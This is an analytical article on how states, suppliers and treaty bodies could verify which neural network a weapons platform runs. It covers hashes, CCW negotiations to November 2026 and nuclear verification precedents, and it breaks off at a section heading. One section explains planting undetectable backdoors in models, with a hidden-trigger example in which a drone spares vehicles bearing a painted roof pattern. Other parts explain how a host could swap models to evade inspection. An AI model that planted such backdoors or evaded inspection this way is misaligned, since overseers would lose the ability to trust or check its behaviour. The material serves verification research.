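# Verifying which AI model runs in a weapons platform

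## What is being verified, and by whom

Armed forces now fit weapons with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such a network may pick out vehicles in a drone's video or rank targets for a headquarters. Verifying the AI model in a weapons platform means confirming that a given weapon runs one particular network and no other, and that this remains true over time and across a fleet. This is difficult because a technician can copy, alter or reload a network in minutes without changing how the weapon looks.

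Verification here means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party keeps its obligations, as in arms control. Software engineers use the word differently, for checking that a program meets its specification. The host is the party that owns the weapon or the data centre that supports it. The inspector is the party that does the checking, and may be a rival state, a treaty body, a supplier or the host's own test authority. A weapons platform is the vehicle, launcher or munition together with its sensors, computers, links and weapon release.

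*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities. It classes 14 of them as deployed, based on data that end in 2024.

### From camera to weapon release

In one plausible design for a small armed drone, a camera sends perhaps thirty frames a second over a cable to the mission computer, a small board with a processor suited to neural networks. A short program shrinks each frame to the size the network accepts. The network returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.86". Another program links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that a moving truck is tracked as one object. Guidance code turns the truck's position in the image into steering commands and sends them to the flight controller,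 a separate, simpler computer that sets the speed of the motors.

Another circuit drops the munition or arms the fuze when it receives the right signal. In some designs, an operator sends that signal over a radio link by pressing a button. In others, the mission computer sends it as soon as some condition holds, for example that the label is "truck", the score is above 0.8 and the position is inside a set area.

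The network in this drone is an on-board model, because it runs on a computer inside the weapon. A remote model runs in a data centre. The drone sends its video there over a link, a much larger network processes it, and coordinates or a list of suggested targets go back to the weapon or its operators. The drone may carry no neural network itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list systems suited to each arrangement. The Russian Lancet, a munition that reportedly finds its own targets and crashes into them, suits an on-board model, while command systems such as the American Project Maven suit a remote one. On-board models keep working when an enemy jams the link. A force can also combine the two, with a remote model choosing the area and an on-board model guiding the weapon over the last few hundred metres.

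The neural network is only one step on this path. If someone lowers the threshold in the release condition from 0.8 to 0.5, the drone will attack objects it would not have attacked before, even though the network has not changed. Anyone making a promise about "the model" in a weapon therefore has to state which parts of the path the promise covers.

### Weights, files and hashes

A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers used in them. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the weights determine what the network does. From here on, "model" means a trained neural network, including its structure, its weights and the code needed to run it.

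Models vary widely in size. A small detector with three million weights, at two bytes each, fits in a six-megabyte file, about the size of a high-quality photograph. A language model with 200 billion weights needs 400 gigabytes at the same precision and several data-centre processors to run. A drone keeps its model file in storage. When the drone powers on, its mission computer copies the file into working memory and runs the model from there. Updates arrive by cable, memory card or radio, and may be prompted by a new enemy vehicle, different camouflage, snow on the ground or a bug. Some replace only the weights, some change only settings such as the threshold, and some replace all the software, including the operating system.

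The usual way to identify a file is by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used formula for computing hashes, turns any file into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The two words differ by a single bit in the usual encoding, but their hashes have no visible similarity. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to a file.

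This makes a hash useful between parties who do not want to share the file. A host can hand over the hash of its model today and keep the model secret. If the host shows a file next year, the inspector recomputes the code and sees whether this is the file the host committed to. The secrecy has one gap: anyone who already holds a copy of the file, for instance because it is a model that the public can download, will recognise it from the hash. And a hash identifies a file, which leaves open whether the processor in the weapon is running that file. (Attestation, in which a device signs a report of the software it has loaded, is an attempt to connect the two.)

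### Three senses of "the same model"

Suppose the host has declared a model, meaning it has told the inspector which one it uses, and a later check finds a slightly different one. Whether this counts as "the same model" depends on whether the parties meant identical bytes, descent from the same weights or similar behaviour. Even in ordinary circumstances, a model can meet one of these criteria but not another.

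| What someone does with the declared model | Identical bytes? | Derived from the same weights? | Behaves alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the file to another drone | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same hardware and settings |
| Converts the file for a different processor | Usually not | Yes | Nearly always |
| Compresses it by rounding each weight to fewer digits | No | Yes | Mostly, though borderline cases can flip |
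| Fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on pictures of a new vehicle | No | Yes | Not for that vehicle, and perhaps not for others |
| Trains a fresh model to imitate its outputs | No | No | Possibly, on the inputs tested |

The cleanest standard is that the deployed file must match the declared file byte for byte, which comparing hashes can confirm. But this standard is brittle, because a fleet with two types of processor will often need two different files made from one trained model. Every routine patch also breaks the match, so the host must declare each new version.

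If models count as the same when they descend from the same weights, a model can be converted or compressed and still count as the same. It can also be fine-tuned, which can teach it to pick out a kind of target it used to ignore. That would be an odd standard for a treaty about what weapons may attack, but it is close to the right one for a supplier who wants to know whether a customer is using its product.

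Similar behaviour is closest to what most people care about, and the hardest to define. Compressing a model might change its score for a truck from 0.81 to 0.79, which matters little unless the threshold for attacking is 0.8. In that case, a drone running the original model would attack and one running the compressed model would not. The parties would have to agree on the test inputs and on how much disagreement to allow, and two models that agree on ten thousand pictures may still disagree on the next one.

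A weapon may perform differently than it did in trials even if its model is identical, byte for byte. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert, though its weights have not changed. Confirming a model's identity therefore lets an inspector rely on earlier test results only for conditions like those of the test.

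### Three questions about a weapon

*Is the declared model loaded?* This is the narrowest question an inspector can ask, since it concerns one unit at one moment, and most technical proposals begin with it. It is harder to answer than it sounds because the inspector has to learn what a computer is running from equipment that somebody else may control.

Inspectors need to know whether the model stays loaded on every drone. A fleet of a thousand drones updated monthly has 12,000 updates a year, and each could change a file, by design or otherwise. Sampling gives limited assurance. If ten of the thousand drones carry a different model and an inspector examines fifty at random, the chance of missing all ten is about 60 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the inspector would have to examine roughly 260. The result would hold only for the day of the visit, because the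 host could reload the drones that evening.

Something else may control the weapon even if the declared model is present, unaltered and running. A second model could be running on another processor, a few lines of ordinary code could discard the network's output under some condition, or the flight controller could accept steering commands from a remote model over the radio. A hash of the model file does almost nothing to rule these out. An inspector has to examine the whole platform and identify every route by which a signal can reach the motors and the weapon release.

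A host can satisfy an inspector on one of these points and fail on another. People often disagree about whether verification is feasible because they have different points in mind.

### Three kinds of inspector

Verification is easiest for a force checking its own weapons. Its test authority can open the drone, read the storage, watch an update and order a unit to hand over its logs. The risks are error, a field unit that loads unapproved software, a dishonest contractor or an enemy intruder, and nearly everyone in the organisation wants the check to succeed. Gaps in the force's knowledge tend to come from contracts. A company that treats its weights or source code as a trade secret may deliver a sealed package, which the force can identify without knowing much about its contents.

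A model's supplier knows the model thoroughly but knows very little about the weapon it runs in. The supplier has the original file and can compute its hash in a second, but the customer has the hardware and may run the model on a classified network that the supplier's staff cannot access. The supplier would like to know whether the customer has fine-tuned the model, passed it on, or put it into a kind of weapon that the contract excludes. Here the customer is the host, so any reports the supplier receives come through the customer.

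A rival state or a treaty body normally has no access to either the model or the platform, and the host has good reasons to keep it that way. Someone who obtains the weights of a targeting model can take their time searching for a paint scheme or decoy that defeats it, and a close look at the drone reveals its sensors and radio links. An inspector cannot rely on a measuring device that the host supplies, and the host will not let an inspector plug in a device that might copy the weights or leave something behind. A treaty body also answers to many governments, any of which might leak the body's findings.

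A check that is adequate for one inspector can be useless to another. A force's own technician can connect a cable, have the mission computer report the hash of its model file, and rely on the result. A rival who did the same could not rely on it, because the host could have built the computer to report a false hash.

### The law after the November 2026 review conference

No treaty yet obliges a state to let anyone else make such a check. The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. States have discussed the subject there since 2014. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) defines these weapons as ones that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This category overlaps only partly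 with weapons that carry a neural network. The Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s homed in on radars by itself using simple tracking functions, while a drone that detects targets with a neural network may still wait for a human to fire.

A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which followed, most states that took a position wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, but the conference works by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and early on 21 November "elaborate" replaced it. The United States had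 proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The 128 states parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The drafts contain little on verification, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood that December, has no clause on it. Its closest provisions apply to the state that owns the weapon, which should conduct legal reviews and tests and must have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. One provision touches on the identity of software, saying that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A state can only do that if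 it knows when a modification has occurred, so the provision presupposes that a force checks its own weapons. States may voluntarily exchange review practices, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

Later versions seem to have kept to this pattern. The July 2026 draft called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, judging by the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wanted two more provisions, both on what such weapons may target. The group's chair presented the adopted report in September. He covered its definition of the weapons, the applicable law, human control, risk mitigation and accountability, but mentioned no verification measure, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting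 Parties*.

On the last day of the September session, the chair put on record that the definition is based on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers meant it for. A drone's capabilities depend heavily on its software, so an update could move the same airframe into or out of the category, which the negotiators may not have intended. An inspector applying this definition would want to know what software a drone could load as well as what it has loaded. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. If other governments take that view, an inspector from a rival state will have to work without either.

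## Why inspecting or testing software does not settle its identity

Even if a government handed over its source code and training data, an inspector could not be sure what its drones run. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also opposed a global ban on such weapons, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used supposed unverifiability as a pretext. Still, the commission expected that binding limits would need effective verification, and it asked the US Departments of Defense and Energy to develop ways of showing other countries that a weapon works as intended without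 revealing sensitive details.

The position had changed little five years later. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) finds no equivalent for AI. Six arguments support this pessimism, and some are much stronger than others.

### The same hardware can run either program

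In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing and attacking targets by themselves but allow remotely controlled ones. A permitted weapon might already find, track and rank targets, then wait for a human to send a "go" signal. Converting it to a banned one "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A cruder remotely controlled vehicle might need only new software if it already had good sensors and a general-purpose computer. If a small drone's mission computer controls weapon release, someone could convert the drone by deleting the line of code that waits for the operator to press a button.

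The outside of a weapon gives only weak evidence about its software. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator presumably acts by itself. But a vehicle that has a link may not need it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) add in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an inspector may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

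Some forces now buy the airframe and the software separately. Two companies are building the US Air Force's first drone wingmen, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, while six others compete to supply the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). In November 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's software had flown such aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. An inspector who recognises an airframe bought this way still cannot tell from it whose software flies the aircraft.

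Gubrud and Altmann raised an objection to their own argument, which is that an autonomous weapon useful in war would probably need extensive development and testing in its autonomous mode, and a state would struggle to hide this. The objection may be weakening. Shield AI says its software helped Honeywell Aerospace achieve autonomous flight after six weeks instead of 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). The figure is the vendor's and concerns flying, which is easier than finding and attacking the right target. In any case, the objection applies to a whole new capability. A host that fine-tunes its declared model to attack one more kind of vehicle needs no conspicuous trials, so watching test ranges does little to establish which model a weapon carries.

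A treaty could avoid the problem by limiting things that inspectors can see. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because bomb bays and weapon mounts under the wings are visible. He also thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

### An update can follow the inspector's visit

Altmann points out that a force could quickly upload a modified control program after an inspector has examined the original and found nothing wrong. Lamberth and Scharre likewise note that updating software is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant.

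Periodic inspections deter cheating only if cheating takes longer than the gap between visits. If a missile takes a year to build, an inspector who comes every six months has a fair chance of seeing it half-finished. But a six-megabyte detector takes less than a second to copy at ordinary speeds, and a 400-gigabyte language model takes under seven minutes at one gigabyte a second. A host that needs ten minutes to load the declared model before a visit, and ten minutes to remove it afterwards, could run a different model for most of the day even if inspectors came daily.

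Lamberth and Scharre discuss two remedies. The first is to install a device on each weapon that alerts inspectors whenever the software changes. This would require further technical work and a permanent foreign presence on the weapon, and it could make a crisis worse. If an army legally patched its drones on the eve of a war, its rivals might interpret the alert as a breach. The second is to fix the permitted code in hardware, using read-only memory or a single-purpose chip. The host could then change the code only by changing the chip, which is slower and easier to notice. But the host could no longer update its drones quickly, and the inspector would still have to rule out control by another processor.

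When people trust each other, the same speed is an advantage. A technician can recompute a hash about as quickly as a colleague can reload a file, so a force can recheck the software on its own drones after every update.

### Nobody can point to a missing program

A host can show that a drone contains the declared model by pointing to its file, but has no similar way to show that the drone contains no other. A second program could sit on any processor in the drone, even the camera's or the radio's, perhaps encrypted or split into pieces, or it could be sent by radio on the day of use. Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and they expect states would find the attempt far too intrusive. Gubrud adds that even clear, well-documented software is hard to interpret, and a host may have obscured its code on purpose.

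No inspection tool can take any program for a mission computer and report, always correctly, whether it would ever fire without the operator's command. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

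For any program P that has nothing to do with weapons, such as a search for a rare kind of number, someone can write a new program that runs P and fires the weapon if P ever finishes. An inspector's tool that could always tell whether a program would ever fire the weapon would therefore also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every P, so the tool cannot exist.

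Rice's theorem concerns all possible programs, running on machines with unlimited memory, so it does not rule out proofs about a particular program. Engineers can write one program in a restricted style and prove that it never fires without a command, and they have produced proofs of comparable difficulty for small operating systems. However, a host will write its software this way only if it wants to convince an inspector. The theorem also has little direct bearing on a neural network that handles each frame in a fixed number of steps, because such a program always finishes. Exact methods can in principle determine whether any possible image would make the network give a particular output, but the time that known methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

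Reading the source code has another weakness, which the programmer Ken Thompson described when he accepted computing's Turing Award. Programmers write source code as text, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a processor can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to tamper with the translation:

1. He altered a compiler so that it recognised the program that checks passwords on the Unix operating system. Whenever it translated that program, it added a second password known to him.
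2. Anyone who read the compiler's own source code would have noticed this. So he added another alteration, which made the compiler recognise when it was translating a new version of itself and insert both alterations again.
3. He translated the altered compiler once, installed the result and deleted both alterations from the source code. From then on, every new compiler built from the clean source contained them anyway.

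Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. He had come across the idea in an Air Force critique of an early computer system's security. He warned that tampering at lower levels, such as in the instructions built into a processor, would be even harder to detect.

This matters if an inspector reads a host's source code and then watches the host build the software with its own tools. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure. The inspector builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to build the same source code again, and compares the outcome bit by bit with the suspect compiler. This requires a compiler that the host has not touched and the host's permission to use it. Even a perfect check of this kind covers only the ordinary code, but a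 neural network's behaviour depends on its weights. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting weights do not yet give evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive.

### Copies leave no trace

When a state scraps a missile under a treaty, inspectors can watch it being cut up and subtract one from the total. They cannot count software down this way, because copying a model file produces an identical file, and neither bears any mark of the copying. A host that gives an inspector its model still has the model, and a host that deletes a file while the inspector watches may have other copies on a backup server, a contractor's laptop or a memory card. NSCAI listed the "inherently transmissible nature of AI algorithms" as one reason the spread of autonomous weapons is hard to control.

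When a contract ends, the customer certifies that it has deleted the model, but the supplier has no independent way to confirm this. Even a customer acting in good faith may not know whether every copy is gone. A large armed force can search only the places it knows about, and a technician may have saved a copy somewhere else years earlier. Encryption helps somewhat, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unusable. But the key is a small file that someone may also have copied, unless it never left the chip that holds it.

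How much a hidden copy matters depends on the hardware needed to run it. A large language model needs expensive data-centre processors, which an inspector can count, but a small detector runs on the drone that the host already has. For on-board models, an inspector can almost take it for granted that hidden copies exist, and does better to ask which copy a weapon has loaded.

### Tests cannot exclude a hidden mode

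An inspector who cannot examine the software might instead show the drone thousands of pictures and compare its outputs with those of the declared model. Suppose the outputs differ on a fraction p of the pictures from which the inspector draws. The chance that n random, independent tests all miss the difference is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n. So if n tests show no difference, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the outputs differ on no more than about 3/n of such pictures.

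With 10,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.03 per cent, or about one picture in 3,300. A camera that takes thirty frames a second takes 3,300 pictures in under two minutes. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests, which is tedious but feasible with a computer.

The calculation works for accidental faults, which turn up in the test pictures about as often as in use. A person who plants a hidden mode will choose a trigger that never turns up by accident. For example, the drone might spare any vehicle with one particular pattern painted on its roof, in an eight-by-eight grid of light and dark squares. Such a grid has about 18 quintillion possible patterns. An inspector who tried 10,000 at random would have less than a one in a quadrillion chance of finding the right one, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. The trigger also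 need not be visible. Ordinary code could swap in another model on a certain date, inside a certain area or after a certain radio message, and a workbench test would reproduce none of these conditions unless the inspector thought of them.

Better tests do not solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a company that trains a model for a client and secretly adds a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. Their first method works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company builds a signature check into the model, so that the output changes if the fine detail of an input contains a valid signature. Since forging a signature is infeasible,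 a tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs has no practical way to find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help the tester make new ones.

An inspector with the weights might be able to spot the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some simple networks, including ones with a single hidden layer, a company can hide tampering even from an inspector who has the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. To tell the resulting network from a clean one, the inspector would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

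A network with one hidden layer is much simpler than a drone's detector, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result to a class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In their construction, the altered and honest networks are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while the network's output barely changes. Someone could use this to make one object pass for another. They also report that one of the 2022 constructions has a flaw that lets people without the key produce manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key provides.

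Their proof applies only if the network's first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and if the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much. Ordinary image detectors have a trained first layer, so the proof does not cover them. Nobody has proved that a host can hide a backdoor in a typical drone model from an inspector who has its weights, but nobody has a method that would reliably find one either.

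The best evidence on how well backdoor detection works in practice comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches its teams developed. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when a set of reference models is available, but it does much worse on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs more computing but was arguably more successful as models grew. Techniques developed for images often failed on language, and nobody found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty. The teams also found that models can pick up exploitable weaknesses by accident, such as associating cows with grass, so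 an inspector who discovers a trigger cannot always tell whether someone put it there.

On-board detectors are small image models, which suit these methods relatively well, and there is also some encouraging theory. Many backdoors get into a model through falsely labelled training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an inspector can reconstruct the trigger rule of any such backdoor by repeating the attacker's training procedure, given the full model and as many labelled examples of triggering and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor of this kind both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The result helps a force that fears a contaminated dataset, provided it can obtain examples of the trigger. It does not help against a host that chooses the random numbers itself or writes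 the mechanism directly into the weights, as a state that builds its own models can do.

Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. More training may not remove it, because a backdoor planted with their signature method can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger alters an input. A third approach is to verify the training itself, with random numbers that the inspector supplies or that both sides generate together. That could suit a force that hires a company for its computing power, but a rival state would have to let the inspector into its training process. Comparing hashes does not help if the host planted the hidden mode before it declared the model, because every drone in the fleet will carry the declared file, hidden mode included.

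### Access that reassures an inspector can weaken the host

The methods that work best against hidden modes require the weights, which are what a host most wants to keep from a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict arises in arms control generally, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without giving the other side a military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states will not reach an agreement, even if one would benefit both.

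In their mathematical model, one of two states may arm in secret. In each round, arming succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ (tau). Both sides are assumed to learn immediately when arming succeeds, so cheating is discovered with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). A deal lasts only if the expected loss from exposure outweighs the expected gain from arming. Letting inspectors in raises τ, but it may also worsen the host's prospects in a war.

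One of these assumptions fits drone software badly, because a successful swap can stay hidden until the drone attacks. The chance of exposure is then only τ. If λ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3, for example, that chance falls from 44 to 30 per cent a round. Inspectors would need more access to make up the difference, which would worsen the conflict with the host's security.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany.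 The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through espionage without inspections. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. A model in a drone's memory is much harder to monitor without inspections.

This conflict is sharper for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. It finds a "dead zone" with almost no arms control agreements where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, as with drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn less about everything else and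 states have accepted intensive inspections. Telling one AI model in a drone from another is a different problem from telling a military drone from a civilian one, but the same reasoning probably applies. A mission computer may also hold navigation software, radio settings and code that the force uses in other weapons, and an inspector who searched it for a second model would see all of them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, which shows what can happen when states fail to resolve the conflict. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between peaceful and military biology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

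Intrusive verification is still possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, can lead rivals that expect deception from each other to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that software might one day confirm how a program behaves without revealing the program itself, which would reduce how much the host reveals.

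### Cooperative hosts and cheating hosts

Even a host that sincerely wants the inspector to reach the right answer cannot show the absence of a program, although it can shorten the search by building a simple weapon and writing code whose behavior is easier to prove. Inspectors also learn the host's secrets whether or not it is cheating. These two problems affect every host. The fact that one airframe can run many programs is less of a problem for an honest host, because it can show the inspector its drones' software even though their appearance does not prove its innocence.

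The other three arguments depend mainly on deceit. A force checking its own drones has no reason to swap the software after the check, hide copies from itself or plant a hidden mode. But it may have bought its model from a company or adapted one that the public can download. The force is then honest but the trainer may not be, which is the situation Goldwasser and colleagues analysed. A supplier checking a customer has the opposite worry. It trusts the model because it made it, but it may not trust the customer.

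An inspector from a rival state does not know whether the host is honest, so it has to allow for everything a cheating host could do. An honest host therefore cannot clear itself of suspicion just by behaving honestly. For this reason, Gubrud and Altmann gave up on certifying weapons in advance and proposed checking sealed records of attacks afterwards.

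## What nuclear arms control learned about trusting the other side's equipment

Nuclear inspectors have often had to check a weapon whose contents the host would not show them. The best-known case comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres and which the Soviet Union planned to station at some former SS-20 bases. American negotiators feared that an SS-25's sealed launch canister could hide an SS-20.

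### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles differed in their stages as well as their warheads, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history. The SS-20 had two stages and three warheads, while the SS-25 had three stages and one warhead. Their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long, respectively. The missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar railcars, in canisters of similar size and weight. Fujimoto and Benz go further, calling the missiles "externally identical" and saying that their warheads told them apart.

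Inspectors used these differences in different places. At Votkinsk, the Soviet factory that assembled the SS-25, Americans lived beside the gate and X-rayed railcars to measure the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also look into an open canister. At the missile bases they measured fast neutrons, which warheads emit and which pass through a canister wall. One warhead gives a different pattern of neutrons from three, as *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, from the same history, explains. The two governments set out the procedure in December 1989 in their *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*:

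1. The Americans chose two missiles of each type from nine that the Soviets presented. Soviet staff took readings at 57 or more points on a grid beneath each canister and at 16 points along its top and side, while the Americans watched. The Soviets then opened one canister of each type, again at the Americans' choice, to show which missile it held.
2. At later inspections, the Americans picked up to ten of the points beneath a canister and up to four along the top, and compared the new readings with those from the SS-25.
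3. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the reference, the missile passed. If any was not, the Soviets had to open the canister.
4. Even if every missile passed, the Soviets had to open one canister that the Americans selected.

The neutron readings were only a proxy for the type of missile. The 50 per cent margin was wide enough that an SS-20 fitted with a single warhead might have passed. Opening a canister partly made up for this, since the host could not know in advance which one the inspectors would pick.

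Both sides deliberately chose a crude instrument. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993) explains that the detector counted neutrons without measuring their energy, because both governments worried that energy readings might reveal how a warhead was designed. They considered all gamma-ray detectors unacceptable. Even proposals to mask the sensitive part of a gamma-ray detector's data met with scepticism, because the other side might find a way to recover it.

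The Soviets could also study the American detectors. Under the 1989 memorandum, the Americans brought three. The Soviets bought one and examined it for thirty days before deciding whether to permit its use. The other two stayed at the point of entry in the inspectors' tamper-proof containers, inside a store that neither side could open alone. The Soviets could partly dismantle these too if the Americans were present, and the Americans could test them afterwards. The memorandum lists permitted equipment down to the model of pocket calculator. It also excludes any device that can perform functions unconnected with the inspection, a rule that suits a neutron counter much better than a modern computer, which can be programmed to do many other things.

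The X-ray machine at the Votkinsk missile factory led to a confrontation even though the treaty provided for it. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans stored its magnetic tapes, among other things. On 9 March they sent three missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans X-ray them, although they opened one canister. The US Secretary of State protested. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory agreeing on changes, and the machine was running by the end of the month.

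### Treaties counted missiles more often than warheads

The neutron check was the only part of INF verification that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories. The rest relied mainly on what inspectors could see or measure from outside, and on rules for what to presume when they could not. A missile's range was presumed to be the greatest distance over which its owner had tested it. Each missile was counted as carrying the largest number of warheads listed for its type, whatever it actually carried.

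Other US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties also limited missiles more than warheads. Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, note that access to warheads can reveal sensitive information about them, and that inspections can slow military operations. The rules also have to be reciprocal, so the US Air Force and Navy must accept any rule that US negotiators demand of Russia.

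Negotiators could write a similar presumption for AI. If a state had ever tested a type of drone in a mode where it selects its own targets, every drone of that type would count as autonomous, whatever software it carried. An inspector would then not need to identify the software. But a state would get no credit for drones it kept under human control, and the rule would not help a supplier or test authority that needs to know which software version is loaded.

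The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 used neutron detectors to answer a simpler question, whether an object contained any nuclear material. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* gives the test for long-range cruise missiles. The host's staff take two background readings at least ten metres away and average them to get b. They then take two readings at each of up to four points the inspectors choose along the missile. If the average at every point is no more than b + 4√b, the missile passes. For a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. Neutron counts vary randomly, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about √b, so an object with no nuclear material would exceed the limit at a given point only about once in 30,000 tries. To check that a container is not blocking neutrons, the host can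 place a neutron source inside it and measure how many neutrons get out.

Sandia had designed the original detector for the INF Treaty, and Sandia Lab News reports that the parties later approved it for START and its successor, New START. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could count the warheads on an individual missile, but the host could cover them first. Inspectors used the detector to check objects that the host said were not nuclear. The host also marked each missile with a permanent identifier and gave the other side the number. A serial number on a drone would similarly help an inspector track one airframe over the years, but it would give no information about the drone's software.

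### A device that shows only a light

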